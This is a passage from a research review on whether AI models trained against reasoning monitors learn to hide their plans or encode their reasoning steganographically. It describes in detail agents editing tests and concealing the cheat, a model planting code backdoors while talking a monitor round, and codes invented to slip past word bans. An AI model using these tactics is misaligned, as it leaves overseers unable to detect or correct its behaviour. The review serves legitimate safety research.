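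*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. It mainly makes success more reliable on tasks the base model can already do, but may bring out new behavior on tasks near the edge of the model's abilities. If this also applies to codes, a model will most easily learn those it already produces occasionally, and would take much longer to learn an elaborate invented language. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise found conflicting rewards significantly harder to optimize, which they attribute to a strong bias toward transparent reasoning.

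Baker and colleagues think that enough reinforcement learning could overcome that bias and lead an agent to a language its monitor cannot read. A model might also learn a code from another model instead of finding it by trial and error. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model with low opaque depth could learn steganography this way from one with high opaque depth.

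### Two precedents

Neural networks were hiding information from detectors well before reasoning models existed. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a system that translates between aerial photographs and maps, which they trained on about 1,000 unpaired images of each kind. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. The maps had to look real to a third network, called a discriminator, and the reconstructed photograph had to match the original. These goals conflict because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

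The system met both goals by storing the missing details in the map as a faint pattern. In one case it reproduced the black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only solid gray there. Chu and colleagues made the pattern visible by increasing the contrast. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG.

All three conditions from the invented example hold here. Keeping the details improved the system's score, the map was their only path to the second network, and the discriminator did not detect the pattern. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the image, where the system could store the details openly. But the system's behavior is an example of steganographic messaging rather than reasoning, since the first network already had the details.

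CycleGAN's hidden pattern was also much easier to find. Pixels have continuous values, so the training procedure can calculate which tiny change to each pixel would improve the reconstruction, and the network doesn't have to find the pattern by chance. A reasoning trace consists of separate words that the model samples, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not calculate how tiny changes to those words would affect the result. Sheffield and colleagues consider this difference important. They think reinforcement learning searches mainly among the kinds of text that pretraining makes likely, whereas training through continuous states can produce signals that mean nothing to a human reader.

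In the other precedent, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative while discarding information about the writer's race. A second network, the adversary, tried to infer race from the first network's internal representation of the tweet. The race labels were estimated from location and wording. Training adjusted the first network to make the adversary fail, and it appeared to succeed completely. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

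Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier on the finished representations, using the same design and data as the adversary. It still identified race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 63.1% when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. Without any adversary, the figures were 64.5% and 71.5%, so the training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested.

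Some of the signal may simply have survived training, and the main tasks had no inherent connection with race, so this does not show that the network had developed a code for it. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets that still revealed their writers' race tended to contain rarer words, which the training had fewer chances to adjust. The experiment is better evidence about monitors, because a detector that takes part in training can fall to chance accuracy while a fresh one still finds the information. Elazar and Goldberg therefore recommend checking the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

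Stronger adversaries helped only to a limited extent. With five at once, the new classifier's accuracy on the positive-or-negative task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

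## What happens when models are trained against a monitor of their reasoning?

In the invented example, the agent earned the most by cheating and leaving its plan out of the trace. In March 2025, OpenAI published the first experiment to show a language model learning to hide its cheating in this way. Its two stages used different agents and gave the monitor different things to read.

### What a monitor gains from the trace

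Before penalizing anything, Baker and colleagues measured how much reading the reasoning trace helps a monitor. They studied what was then OpenAI's most advanced model during training on adding features to code repositories. The model learned two tricks that worked on nearly every task. It could make the program exit before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks leave recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could find instances afterward with a simple text search and see which ones the monitors had missed.

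| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Both monitors were GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent. The one with access to the trace flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. It also flagged cheats that worked only on particular tasks. Sometimes the agent decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and sometimes it wrote its own version of the pandas data library to replace the functions that checked its work. Once the team fixed the bugs behind the two general tricks, the agent's use of them dropped sharply.

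OpenAI expects reasoning traces to matter more as agents do more work. A reviewer might never find one planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code, but could easily notice an agent writing in its trace that it plans to cheat.

### The penalized agent

To test a penalty, Baker and colleagues switched to a less advanced agent and made its cheating easy to measure. They let it edit the tests and the testing software, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the code, but editing the tests was the cheat the agent learned most easily. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the trace because the researchers wanted to study the trace in isolation.

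Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, and its reasoning showed its plans more openly. By the halfway point, the unchanged monitor caught nearly all of the cheating.

Another agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, it solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the unpenalized agent. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it catches) fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the agent considered a few ways to fix the problem and mentioned some functions to check, then edited a unit test to make it pass trivially.

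Baker and colleagues also compared the penalty with using the same monitor as a filter. An agent trained without the penalty could try each task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalized agent solved more tasks honestly than the filtered agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, however, cheating rose quickly among the penalized agent's accepted solutions, while it stayed low for the filtered agent. But by the middle of training, the filtered agent often used all 32 attempts without producing one that the monitor would accept.

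A filter only discards attempts, so a rare cheat that the monitor misses gets through but doesn't become more common. Training with the penalty, however, reinforces that cheat.

A developer trying to keep the early benefit by stopping training before the agent starts hiding its cheating would need a separate measure of cheating to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues had such a measure, so they could see when the hiding began.

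### Omission rather than a code

Researchers usually call the penalized agent's behavior obfuscation, a word that covers both leaving a plan out and writing it in code. Baker and colleagues found evidence that the agent left its plan out, but not that it encoded the plan in its reasoning. They describe the agent as writing harmless-looking reasoning and then cheating in ways it had not explicitly reasoned about.

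One suggested test is to run other monitors on the same reasoning trace. If any of them can predict the cheating, the trace contained information about it. If they all fail, the plan may be missing from the trace, or it may be there in a form the monitors can't read.

Anwar and colleagues came closer to telling these apart. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of task, each with an easy way to cheat. In Python programming problems, the model saw two of the three tests and could write code that passed only those two. In hard math problems, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate theorems into the proof language Lean, where the reward required only that the translation compile, so a meaningless statement that compiled could earn it. The monitor read the prompt and the trace.

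On the Python problems, the penalized model followed the same course as OpenAI's agent. It cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

During training, Anwar and colleagues also estimated how much each trace revealed about the output that followed it. They compared the probability that the model would produce an output after its own trace with the average probability of the same output across sixteen traces for the same prompt. If the model is equally likely to write the same cheating solution after any of its traces, the two numbers match and the estimate is zero. If a trace contains an encoded message that steers the model toward one output, the estimate should be high, because the calculation uses the model's own probabilities and the model can read its own encoding.

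A working covert code would therefore have kept this estimate high while the monitor's accuracy fell. On the Python and math problems, the two fell together, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). On the Lean task they were barely related. The decline in the estimate is consistent with omission but doesn't prove it, because the estimate is also zero when a model always gives the same cheating answer. In that case, the trace can't reveal anything more about the output, even if it states the plan openly.

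The traces also remained easy to read. A separate model scored the final penalized models' traces for legibility, and the averages were between 3.95 and 4 out of 4 on all three tasks. A code made of odd symbols would probably have lowered those scores, but a plan disguised as ordinary reasoning might not have. On the math problems, the same model rated the traces more complete with the penalty than without it (3.3 against 2.1 out of 4), even though the monitor was less accurate, so a trace that looks thorough can still be misleading.

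### Tasks that need written steps

Most of the cheats in these experiments required almost no reasoning. Anwar and colleagues also built a task where leaving out reasoning would make the right answer harder to reach. They gave models simple equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044 and rewarded them for giving the right answer while making the monitor expect a wrong one. In an honest trace, the model subtracts 4, divides 3,040 by 32 and gets 95. A model can make the trace look like a failed attempt by leaving out a step, but it then has to do that step internally.

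A model with 3 billion parameters needed written steps to solve these equations. Trained on the task reward alone, it got almost all of them right, with responses of about 150 tokens. When a reward for fooling the monitor was added, the monitor rejected nearly all of the model's traces, but its responses shrank to about 100 tokens and its accuracy fell to about 60%. The model was leaving out steps and sometimes making mistakes when it worked them out internally. A 7-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost completely and avoided most of this tradeoff, presumably because it could do more of the arithmetic internally.

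The instructions to both models suggested using diverse languages in the trace, to try to elicit a code. The models switched between existing languages, which the monitor could read, but they generally did not develop a code.

Anwar and colleagues describe one run as full steganography, which emerged only after two further changes. They gave the 3-billion-parameter model an extra reward for traces that predicted its own output, and they told the monitor to accept traces with missing steps. Omission no longer fooled the monitor reliably, and the new reward also discouraged it. The model then wrote traces that strongly predicted its outputs, but the monitor almost always rejected them. The model also failed the task, so the traces did not help it get the answers right, as encoded reasoning would have to.

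Four other runs used the extra reward with the original monitor instructions. In one, the model stopped writing deceptive solutions and wrote clear, complete ones. In the other three, it left out fewer steps but sometimes wrote mistakes that it ignored when it gave its answer. Anwar and colleagues call this a weak form of steganography, since the model can pick out the lines to disregard but the monitor can't.

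A larger experiment at OpenAI rewarded obfuscation directly. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reports two training runs with models the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The runs started from standard models and used a broad mix of tasks, which makes the setting more realistic than most. The researchers scored monitorability by multiplying two rates: the share of cases with a behavior in which the monitor detected it, and the share of cases without the behavior in which the monitor correctly reported none. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25.

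In one run, the reward favored traces that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mainly because the traces became much shorter. Their length leveled off partway through training, but monitorability kept falling, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". Guan and colleagues think this is unlikely to be steganography, though they could not fully rule it out. A one-word trace has little room for a plan, and the reward gave the model no reason to include one, since uninformative traces scored well.

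In the other run, Guan and colleagues penalized three specific topics, including any discussion of reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly on only one of thirteen evaluations, a set of impossible coding tasks where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. They suspect the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training, so the model had few chances to learn from the penalty, though a narrow penalty may also do less damage. They did not vary the settings systematically and draw no strong conclusions from either run.

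### Hiding without a penalty

Training can separate a model's reasoning from its behavior even without a penalty on the reasoning. On the math and Lean tasks, Anwar and colleagues saw the monitor's accuracy drop sharply when they rewarded only the output. Spillover is the term for a change in the trace caused by training that scores only the final answer. For example, the math model would write sensible working with correct intermediate steps, then give an answer that exploited the grader. Any negative number would earn the reward, so the model did not need the working.

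Adding the monitor to the reward worsened the decline on all three tasks, but some of the decline occurred without the monitor. An experimenter who trained only a penalized model would have blamed the penalty for the whole decline. In OpenAI's coding experiment, the unpenalized agent became more open about cheating as it trained, so training without the penalty can't account for a decline in the penalized agent's openness.

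This kind of spillover does not always happen either. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, in which nobody directly rewarded or penalized the content of the reasoning traces. On average, monitorability rose at the start and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. The difference may arise because these runs covered many kinds of work, whereas each of the smaller experiments offered one cheat that worked repeatedly.

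### When a penalty produces less hiding

Several experiments have found little hiding, or found conditions under which it went away. They differ from the OpenAI experiment in what the monitor had access to, how much reward the model could get from honest work, and what kinds of mistakes the monitor made.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who argues that OpenAI's design made hiding the easiest option. If the monitor had seen the agent's edits as well as its reasoning trace, the agent would have had to disguise both, and fixing the code might have been easier.

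An Anthropic study described in the same essay partly supports him. Anthropic trained its model Sonnet 3.7 to plant subtle backdoors in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its trace to devise better backdoors. When the monitor saw both the trace and the code, the model used the trace to argue that the backdoor was harmless. Showing the monitor the code as well as the trace was therefore not enough by itself, because the model could persuade the monitor. When the model faced both monitors at once, it could not use its reasoning to plant backdoors more successfully without alerting the monitor that read the trace. Planting a subtle backdoor takes some thought, unlike editing a test, so this is one of the few results about whether a model can hide reasoning that is useful for its task.

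A monitor that sees both an agent's reasoning and its actions can still give too much weight to the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News article from September, describes research into monitoring that fails when the reasoning is the main clue. Judging by the article's subject and date, that research was probably *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026). Shiromani and Richter had a second model rewrite an agent's reasoning to sound well intentioned, while leaving every command and output unchanged. They did not train any model against a monitor. A monitor couldn't detect about 23% of the cheats from the actions alone. Of these, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught 96% before the rewriting and 4% afterward.

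That evaluates monitors, not what models learn. When live agents were instructed to write innocent-sounding accounts of their own cheating, a monitor adjusted to each agent's honest work still caught all 127 cheats. Levy's argument therefore holds best for cheats that are visible in the agent's actions, as editing a test usually is.

The effect also depends on whether honest work earns reward, as it did in the invented example. Hochberg (2026) analyzed this in *Fixed or just hidden?* with a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A penalty on detected cheating can bring a system back to honest work when it is confident that it can solve the task, but can lead it to conceal its cheating when it is not. If a task has no honest solution, and cheating and concealment take little effort, only near-certain detection prevents concealment.

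OpenAI ran its original experiment on its own closed systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reproduced the result with open models. It trained them on Python problems with honest solutions and on a task called Largest Island, where only cheating earned the reward. The models learned to fool the monitor on both, so having an honest solution available is not enough to prevent models from hiding their cheating, at least if cheating remains easier. Detectors reading the models' internal states could still identify most of the cheating.

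The best evidence on how a monitor's mistakes affect training comes from models that wrote no reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalized it when a monitor flagged its output. They repeated each experiment ten times. With ordinary monitors, the model was still cheating at the end of most runs, even though the monitors had been highly accurate before training.

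Wong and colleagues then made artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some of them at random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. A model can learn which cheats a real monitor tends to miss, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for honestly trying to solve the problem.

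Real monitors had weaknesses that the model could exploit. When another language model served as the monitor, the share of cheats followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These features were only very weakly correlated with the monitor's mistakes, so they explain at most a small part of the evasion. They do show that the evasion took the form of reassuring text in plain English. Cheating became less common when Wong and colleagues included easier problems, as Hochberg's model would predict.

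Studies of detectors that read a model's internal state have found similar results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes one in which the research group FAR.AI trained models in a setting that rewarded undetected lies more than honest answers. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.

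It is less clear how heavily to penalize a model. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied a coding task in which models learned to write the expected test results into their code. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, some of the models hid the cheating from an internal detector or justified it in their output. A large penalty produced honest models when the training also kept them close to their original behavior. Wong and colleagues, who used a similar constraint, found that frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating but were also more likely to teach models to evade detection. The two studies used different models, tasks and detectors, and nobody has yet worked out which difference explains the disagreement.

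## Do models replace forbidden words with a working code?

In the experiments on cheating, a model could usually leave its plan out of the trace and cheat anyway. Skaf and colleagues tested what happens when a model needs the words that the monitor punishes. Their study, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is still the main evidence that penalizing the trace can produce a code.

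None of the three tasks involved cheating. The researchers penalized harmless words, such as "heads" and "tails", as stand-ins for language that a developer might want to keep out of the trace. Their monitor searched the trace for forbidden strings, so they could always tell whether a model had evaded it. They did not prompt the models to use a code.

### A new symbol for every ban

In the arithmetic task, a model with 3 billion parameters had to multiply two numbers, such as 234 and 789, which it could do only by writing out smaller steps. The researchers first banned the asterisk it used for multiplication, and the model switched to the word "times". They then banned "times", "x", "by" and a few other strings, and it switched to the typesetting command for a centered dot. For the last round, they banned about 70 alternatives suggested by a language model, and the model doing the arithmetic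 switched to a Unicode character that looks much like an asterisk but was not on the list.

The model reworded its reasoning rather than encoding it, and a person could have followed the working at every stage. The monitor flagged only the multiplication sign, so the numbers carried from one step to the next stayed visible. In a side experiment left out of the paper, members of the team banned the invented word "tumpus" from a logic puzzle, and the model wrote "tumpsus" instead.

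Skaf and colleagues conclude that models tend to choose substitutes that already have the right meaning.

### Two letters for a coin

The coin task has fewer convenient synonyms. The model gets the coin's starting side and a list of flips that gives only whether each one landed on the same side as the one before. It has to name the final side. The penalty covered "Heads" and "Tails", and later "H" and "T" as well.

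In one successful run, the same 3-billion-parameter model wrote "R" for heads and "L" for tails. In other runs it used "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". The researchers saw no existing connection between these letters and the sides of a coin, although "S" and "D" might have started out as abbreviations for "same" and "different".

A model could write such letters without using them and track the coin internally instead. To test this, the researchers wrote the start of the trace themselves and let the model continue. Over 320 problems, the model was right 98% of the time when it wrote the whole trace, and just as often when they supplied the neutral opening "Flip 1:". When they added the same letter to that opening for every problem, accuracy fell to 56% with "R" and 55% with "L", compared with 50% for guessing.

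A score of about half does not mean the model had started guessing, because a model that always relied on the forced first letter would also be right about half the time, even if it made no mistakes of its own. Suppose the coin starts on heads, changes sides on the first flip, stays the same on the second and changes again on the third. With "L" for tails and "R" for heads, the correct trace is L, L, R, and the answer is heads. If the researchers force the first letter to be "R", a model that relies on its trace will continue with R and L, and answer tails. But "R" is the correct first letter in about half of all problems, and forcing it there does no harm. A model that was merely confused by the letter might get the same score, but when the researchers read the traces, they found the model continuing from the forced letter as if it were correct.

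Schulz and colleagues note that their own tests of this kind show only whether the written trace or the model's internal computation prevails when the two disagree. The same limit applies here. The coin task only requires working out whether the number of changes is odd or even. A transformer can do this in parallel, and leading models in 2026 nearly solve such problems without writing anything.

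Small models seem to need the trace. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained models to track the coin using codewords such as "Sun" and "Moon". Reading its own coded trace raised a model's accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, so without the trace it could have done no better than guessing.

### How hard the code was to find

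Skaf and colleagues had to design the reward carefully to get this result. In the coin task, the penalty was

trace penalty = 1 − e^(−0.075*n*)

where *n* is the number of forbidden strings in the trace, with some strings counting slightly less than others. The penalty stays below 1, the reward for a correct answer, so it cannot overwhelm the task. It also gives the model a strong reason to remove the last few forbidden strings. Going from twenty to nineteen gains less than 0.02, while removing the last one gains 0.07.

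A wrong answer in the right format still earned 0.1. Suppose that open reasoning with ten forbidden strings and a working code both lead to the right answer 98% of the time. The average rewards are then:

| Trace | Task reward | Trace penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Nothing, followed by a guess | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Working code | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

A model that wrote nothing and guessed would have received a higher reward than one that reasoned openly, so the researchers subtracted 2 from the reward for any response of 30 tokens or fewer. The model could still guess without finding a code if it wrote more than 30 tokens of filler.

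They also let the model learn the task before they penalized anything, since a code seemed easier to develop once the model knew the task. The ban on "Heads" and "Tails" began at the fifth training step, and the ban on "H" and "T" at the thirtieth. They adjusted the training to keep the model's wording varied, because a model that writes nearly the same trace every time is unlikely to find a code.

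Even with all this help, only one of the three final runs found a solution within six hours. The arithmetic runs, where a synonym was enough, each took one to two hours.

Two further experiments suggest that the model had more trouble finding a code than using one. It learned faster and more reliably when the researchers told it in the prompt to write "Sun" and "Moon". It also learned faster as they mixed more ready-made coded solutions into the training data, up to a tenth of each batch. Quick trials with a 7-billion-parameter model gave results similar to the smaller model's.

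Other attempts have failed altogether. In a series of forum posts surveying research on hidden reasoning, Artem Karpov lists one in which penalizing legible reasoning did not lead a 1.5-billion-parameter model to develop a cipher. In another, reinforcement learning failed to get an 8-billion-parameter model to send coded messages of just three bits.

These failures are little evidence of what would happen in much larger training runs. Skaf and colleagues say their evidence that codes are hard to find is weak. One of their six-hour runs cost about $48 in rented computing, and a leading developer's model makes far more attempts during training than theirs did.

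### Names the model had never seen

In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter model read short stories and answered questions about what the characters believed, such as where one character thought another would look for a letter opener. Training penalized the model for using the characters' names. Some names appeared only in the test stories, so the model had never been penalized for using them.

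The model soon wrote almost no names, and its answers got worse. They improved again as it found other ways to refer to the characters, and its use of ordinary names settled somewhat above zero. It started encoding the unfamiliar names in the test stories almost as soon as the penalty began.

The researchers judged the traces by hand and counted many things as encoding, including initials, nicknames ("Addy" for Addison), Chinese text, lowercase or capital letters, and names run together with the next word ("Jamesreads"). The monitor checked for exact matches, so "JAMES" would get past a ban on "James". A trick like that works on any name, so it is unsurprising that the model also used it on new ones. The model had learned to avoid the usual form of a name, which is much simpler than inventing a secret vocabulary.

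Some of the substitutes were also poor codes. In one trace the model called a character "Raz", and in others it wrote nonsense syllables. Another trace treated the name "Sharon" in the question as a typing error and reasoned about Samuel instead, and a code that mixes up the characters is of little use in a task about who knows what.

The researchers tried forcing symbols into the trace only in the coin task. The story model could already answer the questions reasonably well before training, and the best evidence that the encoded names helped it is that its answers recovered as it began using them.

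In earlier versions of the story task, the model avoided the penalty in several easier ways. When the researchers added the task reward and the penalty together, the model wrote random text without names and stopped trying to answer. It also often put reasoning outside the tags meant for it, where the penalty did not apply. In one early run, the prompt asked for the final answer in lowercase, and the model began writing names in lowercase as well, which got them past the monitor. The researchers then removed that instruction so it would not influence the result.

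Skaf and colleagues worry that penalizing something trivial, such as profanity, could teach a model to hide its reasoning more generally, including reasoning about dangerous plans. In their experiment, a model that learned to hide some names also hid others. They leave open whether a model would hide reasoning about reward hacking in the same way.

### Is a visible cipher hidden?

Karpov objects to calling any of this steganography. A trace that reads "Flip 1: R, Flip 2: L" is openly a record of coin flips. A reader can see that the letters stand for something, and two letters and two sides allow only two possible keys, so one solved problem is enough to show which is right. An overseer could also cut the trace off partway and ask the model what its letters mean.

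Karpov calls this ciphered reasoning, in which a reader can tell that something is being hidden. Steganography requires text that carries two meanings at once. In an acrostic, for example, the first letter of each line belongs to both an ordinary word and a secret one. The "R" in the coin trace has only one meaning. Schulz and colleagues take the same view, because the model learned to avoid the flagged words but its reasoning stayed legible.

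Arguably, whether reasoning is hidden depends on who is looking for it. The coin code counts as steganography under the definition Skaf and colleagues use, because the model relies on it and a search for "Heads" and "Tails" cannot find it. The conference abstract keeps the word "steganography" but also calls the result "an example of models learning to encode their reasoning".

In their codeword experiments, Anwar and colleagues measured this dependence by comparing how much a coded trace improved the accuracy of the model that wrote it with how much it improved the accuracy of another model that read it. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

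| Code in the trace | Code the reader knows | Share of the benefit the reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 92% |
| Four words | Two of the four | 29% |
| Two words | None | 70% |

A model reading its own trace missed almost nothing. Ordinary models could also work out the two-word code, and they succeeded more often when they had more tokens for reasoning. The code was therefore well hidden only from a reader that took the trace literally and did not try to decode it.

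Karpov sees a weakness in defining steganography by its effect on decisions. The definition requires a set of tasks with clear outcomes, and nobody has one for the rare and dangerous cases that matter most.

Both sides agree on what the coin model did, but the word used to describe it matters when someone uses the result to predict how a model would respond to a better monitor. A search for forbidden strings does not penalize text for looking odd, so training gave the model no reason to disguise its code. A language model reading the same trace might flag the unexplained letters, and the penalty would then discourage the code too. When Anwar and colleagues trained models against a language-model monitor, the models fooled it with reasoning that looked genuine, and private codes did not generally appear. Skaf and colleagues accept that their monitor was much cruder than one a developer would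 use, and suggest trying monitors of intermediate ability.

### Hidden messages between models

Earlier research looked at steganographic messaging, which does not require a model to compute in its code. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, studied whether language models would collude by hiding messages from an overseer. Schulz and colleagues cite it as showing that such messaging can emerge when models undergo reinforcement learning under pressure from a monitor.

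Karpov reads its results more cautiously. The behavior that emerged in his survey was "dog-whistling", in which the text is readable but its slant alerts the recipient. The properly steganographic messages came from prompting the models and carried at most about 4.6 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of 24.

In a loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model used a dog whistle to get around a ban on words. It summarized loan applications and then decided on each one from the summary alone. In the biased data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The training penalized any mention of nationality and taught the model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. Its decisions matched the data about 90% of the time. The legitimate rule, that income should exceed expenses, would have matched only 70%, so the summaries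 were clearly conveying nationality. But a model without this training learned at least as much from the summaries as the one that wrote them, so by this measure nothing in them was hidden.

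## How well can current models hide their reasoning?

Skaf and colleagues had to give a small model a lot of help before it found a code for heads and tails, and anyone reading the trace could have broken it. Leading models are far more capable, and several research groups have now deliberately asked or trained models to hide their reasoning. Their results show how close models are to being able to do this, but not whether a model would start doing it under an ordinary trace penalty.

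Developers care about this ability because they want to use traces to rule out dangerous behavior. If a dangerous task requires long written reasoning and the trace contains none, the model presumably isn't working on that task. Schulz and colleagues point out that this argument fails if a model can reason steganographically. They suggest three possible explanations for why nobody has caught a production model doing so: training may put little pressure on models to hide anything in their traces, models may have too little control over what they write there, or the skill may be hard to learn.

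### Two jobs in one piece of text

The experiments test whether the skill is hard to learn. A model receives an ordinary request, such as an algebra word problem, and an unrelated calculation with several dependent steps. It has to answer the request in normal-looking text and record each intermediate result of the calculation in surface details of that text, such as its formatting. It then gives the final result on a separate last line. A monitor, GPT-5-mini, reads everything except the last line and scores how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10.

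The model does all of this in its answer, with its usual reasoning switched off. Schulz and colleagues chose this setup so that the model could not fail because of poor control over its reasoning trace.

They also tested the two parts of the task separately. In the steganographic messaging test, the prompt contained the intermediate results, so the model only had to hide them. In the encoded reasoning test, the model did the calculation in an odd-looking format, without having to answer a request or disguise anything.

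One calculation was the remainder of a running total after division by 2 or 3. The other was a shell game with five cups, which a transformer can follow internally for only a limited number of moves.

In July 2026 the researchers prompted eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with an explanation of the encoding and two worked examples. Each model had to hide ten steps. Several could hide numbers from the prompt accurately without looking suspicious, but essentially none could do this with numbers they had to work out. They got the first few numbers right but did no better than guessing on the rest.

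Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few steps internally and then wrote them down, which is messaging rather than reasoning in the hidden text. No model did better at the shell game with hidden notes than when it had to answer immediately, as it would have if it were using the notes. GPT-5.5 benefited from encoded reasoning after seeing a few examples, but it didn't learn the steganographic version, however many examples it saw.

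Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on five-step calculations. Its reward rose with the number of values it encoded correctly and fell if it looked suspicious. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps, but its steganographic reasoning stalled, with 69% accuracy after 760 training steps.

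That figure sounds better than it is. Each hidden value was either 0 or 1, and the trained model was close to guessing from the third one on. A model that gets the first two values right and guesses the other three would score

(2 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 70%

The discount for suspicious text does not explain the failure, because the messaging run had the same discount. When the model could design its own encoding, it quickly learned both messaging and encoded reasoning, but its steganographic reasoning stayed just above chance.

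### Learning from worked examples

The Qwen model may have failed only because it never happened to discover the skill during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning avoids that problem by training the model to imitate finished examples. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters this way and counted the training steps until a model encoded 95% of the values correctly. Where a model never reached 95%, the table gives its final accuracy. Guessing would score 33% on the running total and 20% on the shell game.

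| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | 40% after 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% after 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% after 21,000 | 1,900 | 50% after 19,000 |
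| Inkling | 1,000 | 36% after 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging, and in five of the eleven cases the model did not learn it. Two of those failures are weak evidence, because the researchers stopped the Inkling run and Qwen's shell-game run after about twice the training that messaging had needed, compared with about ten times for the other three. It is hard to find a pattern in which models succeeded. For example, gpt-oss-120B learned to hide its reasoning for the shell game but not for the running total, which should be easier to compute.

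The researchers also changed one value partway through to check whether the successful models were reading their own hidden notes. Beyond the first three or four steps, no model got back to the correct values. Some carried on from the wrong value, as a model that relied on its notes would. Others produced values that fit neither the original nor the altered version. Schulz and colleagues call this good but inconclusive evidence that the models relied on their notes.

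Schulz and colleagues suspect that the combination is so much harder than its parts because it requires too much in a single pass through the network. The model has to read the last hidden value, work out the next one, encode it and still write something that suits the visible answer. Messaging alone doesn't involve the calculation, and encoded reasoning alone doesn't involve the visible answer. They did not design their experiments to test this explanation, but one of their tasks gives it some support.

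### A packing task full of arbitrary choices

In that task, the model gets a list of items with different weights and has to pack a bag as well as possible. It tries several packings and keeps the best one. The task doesn't determine which packings it should try, so the model can choose ones that record hidden values without making its visible answer worse, which is close to encoded reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues prompted nine models to do this while tracking a value that could switch between two states over 24 steps. Only GPT-5.5 succeeded, encoding every step correctly and giving the right final answer 92% of the time. Without writing out any steps, it was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Leading models can often follow ten such steps internally, but 24 were evidently too many, so the hidden notes must have helped.

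The results of reinforcement learning also depended on the task. The 35-billion-parameter model that had stalled at 69% learned to hide a nine-step calculation perfectly within about twenty training steps, and its text became less suspicious as it learned.

In that run, the model earned a reward for each hidden value. Developers usually reward only the result, so the researchers repeated the run, rewarding only the final answer. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. It also learned to encode every intermediate value correctly, even though it earned no reward for them.

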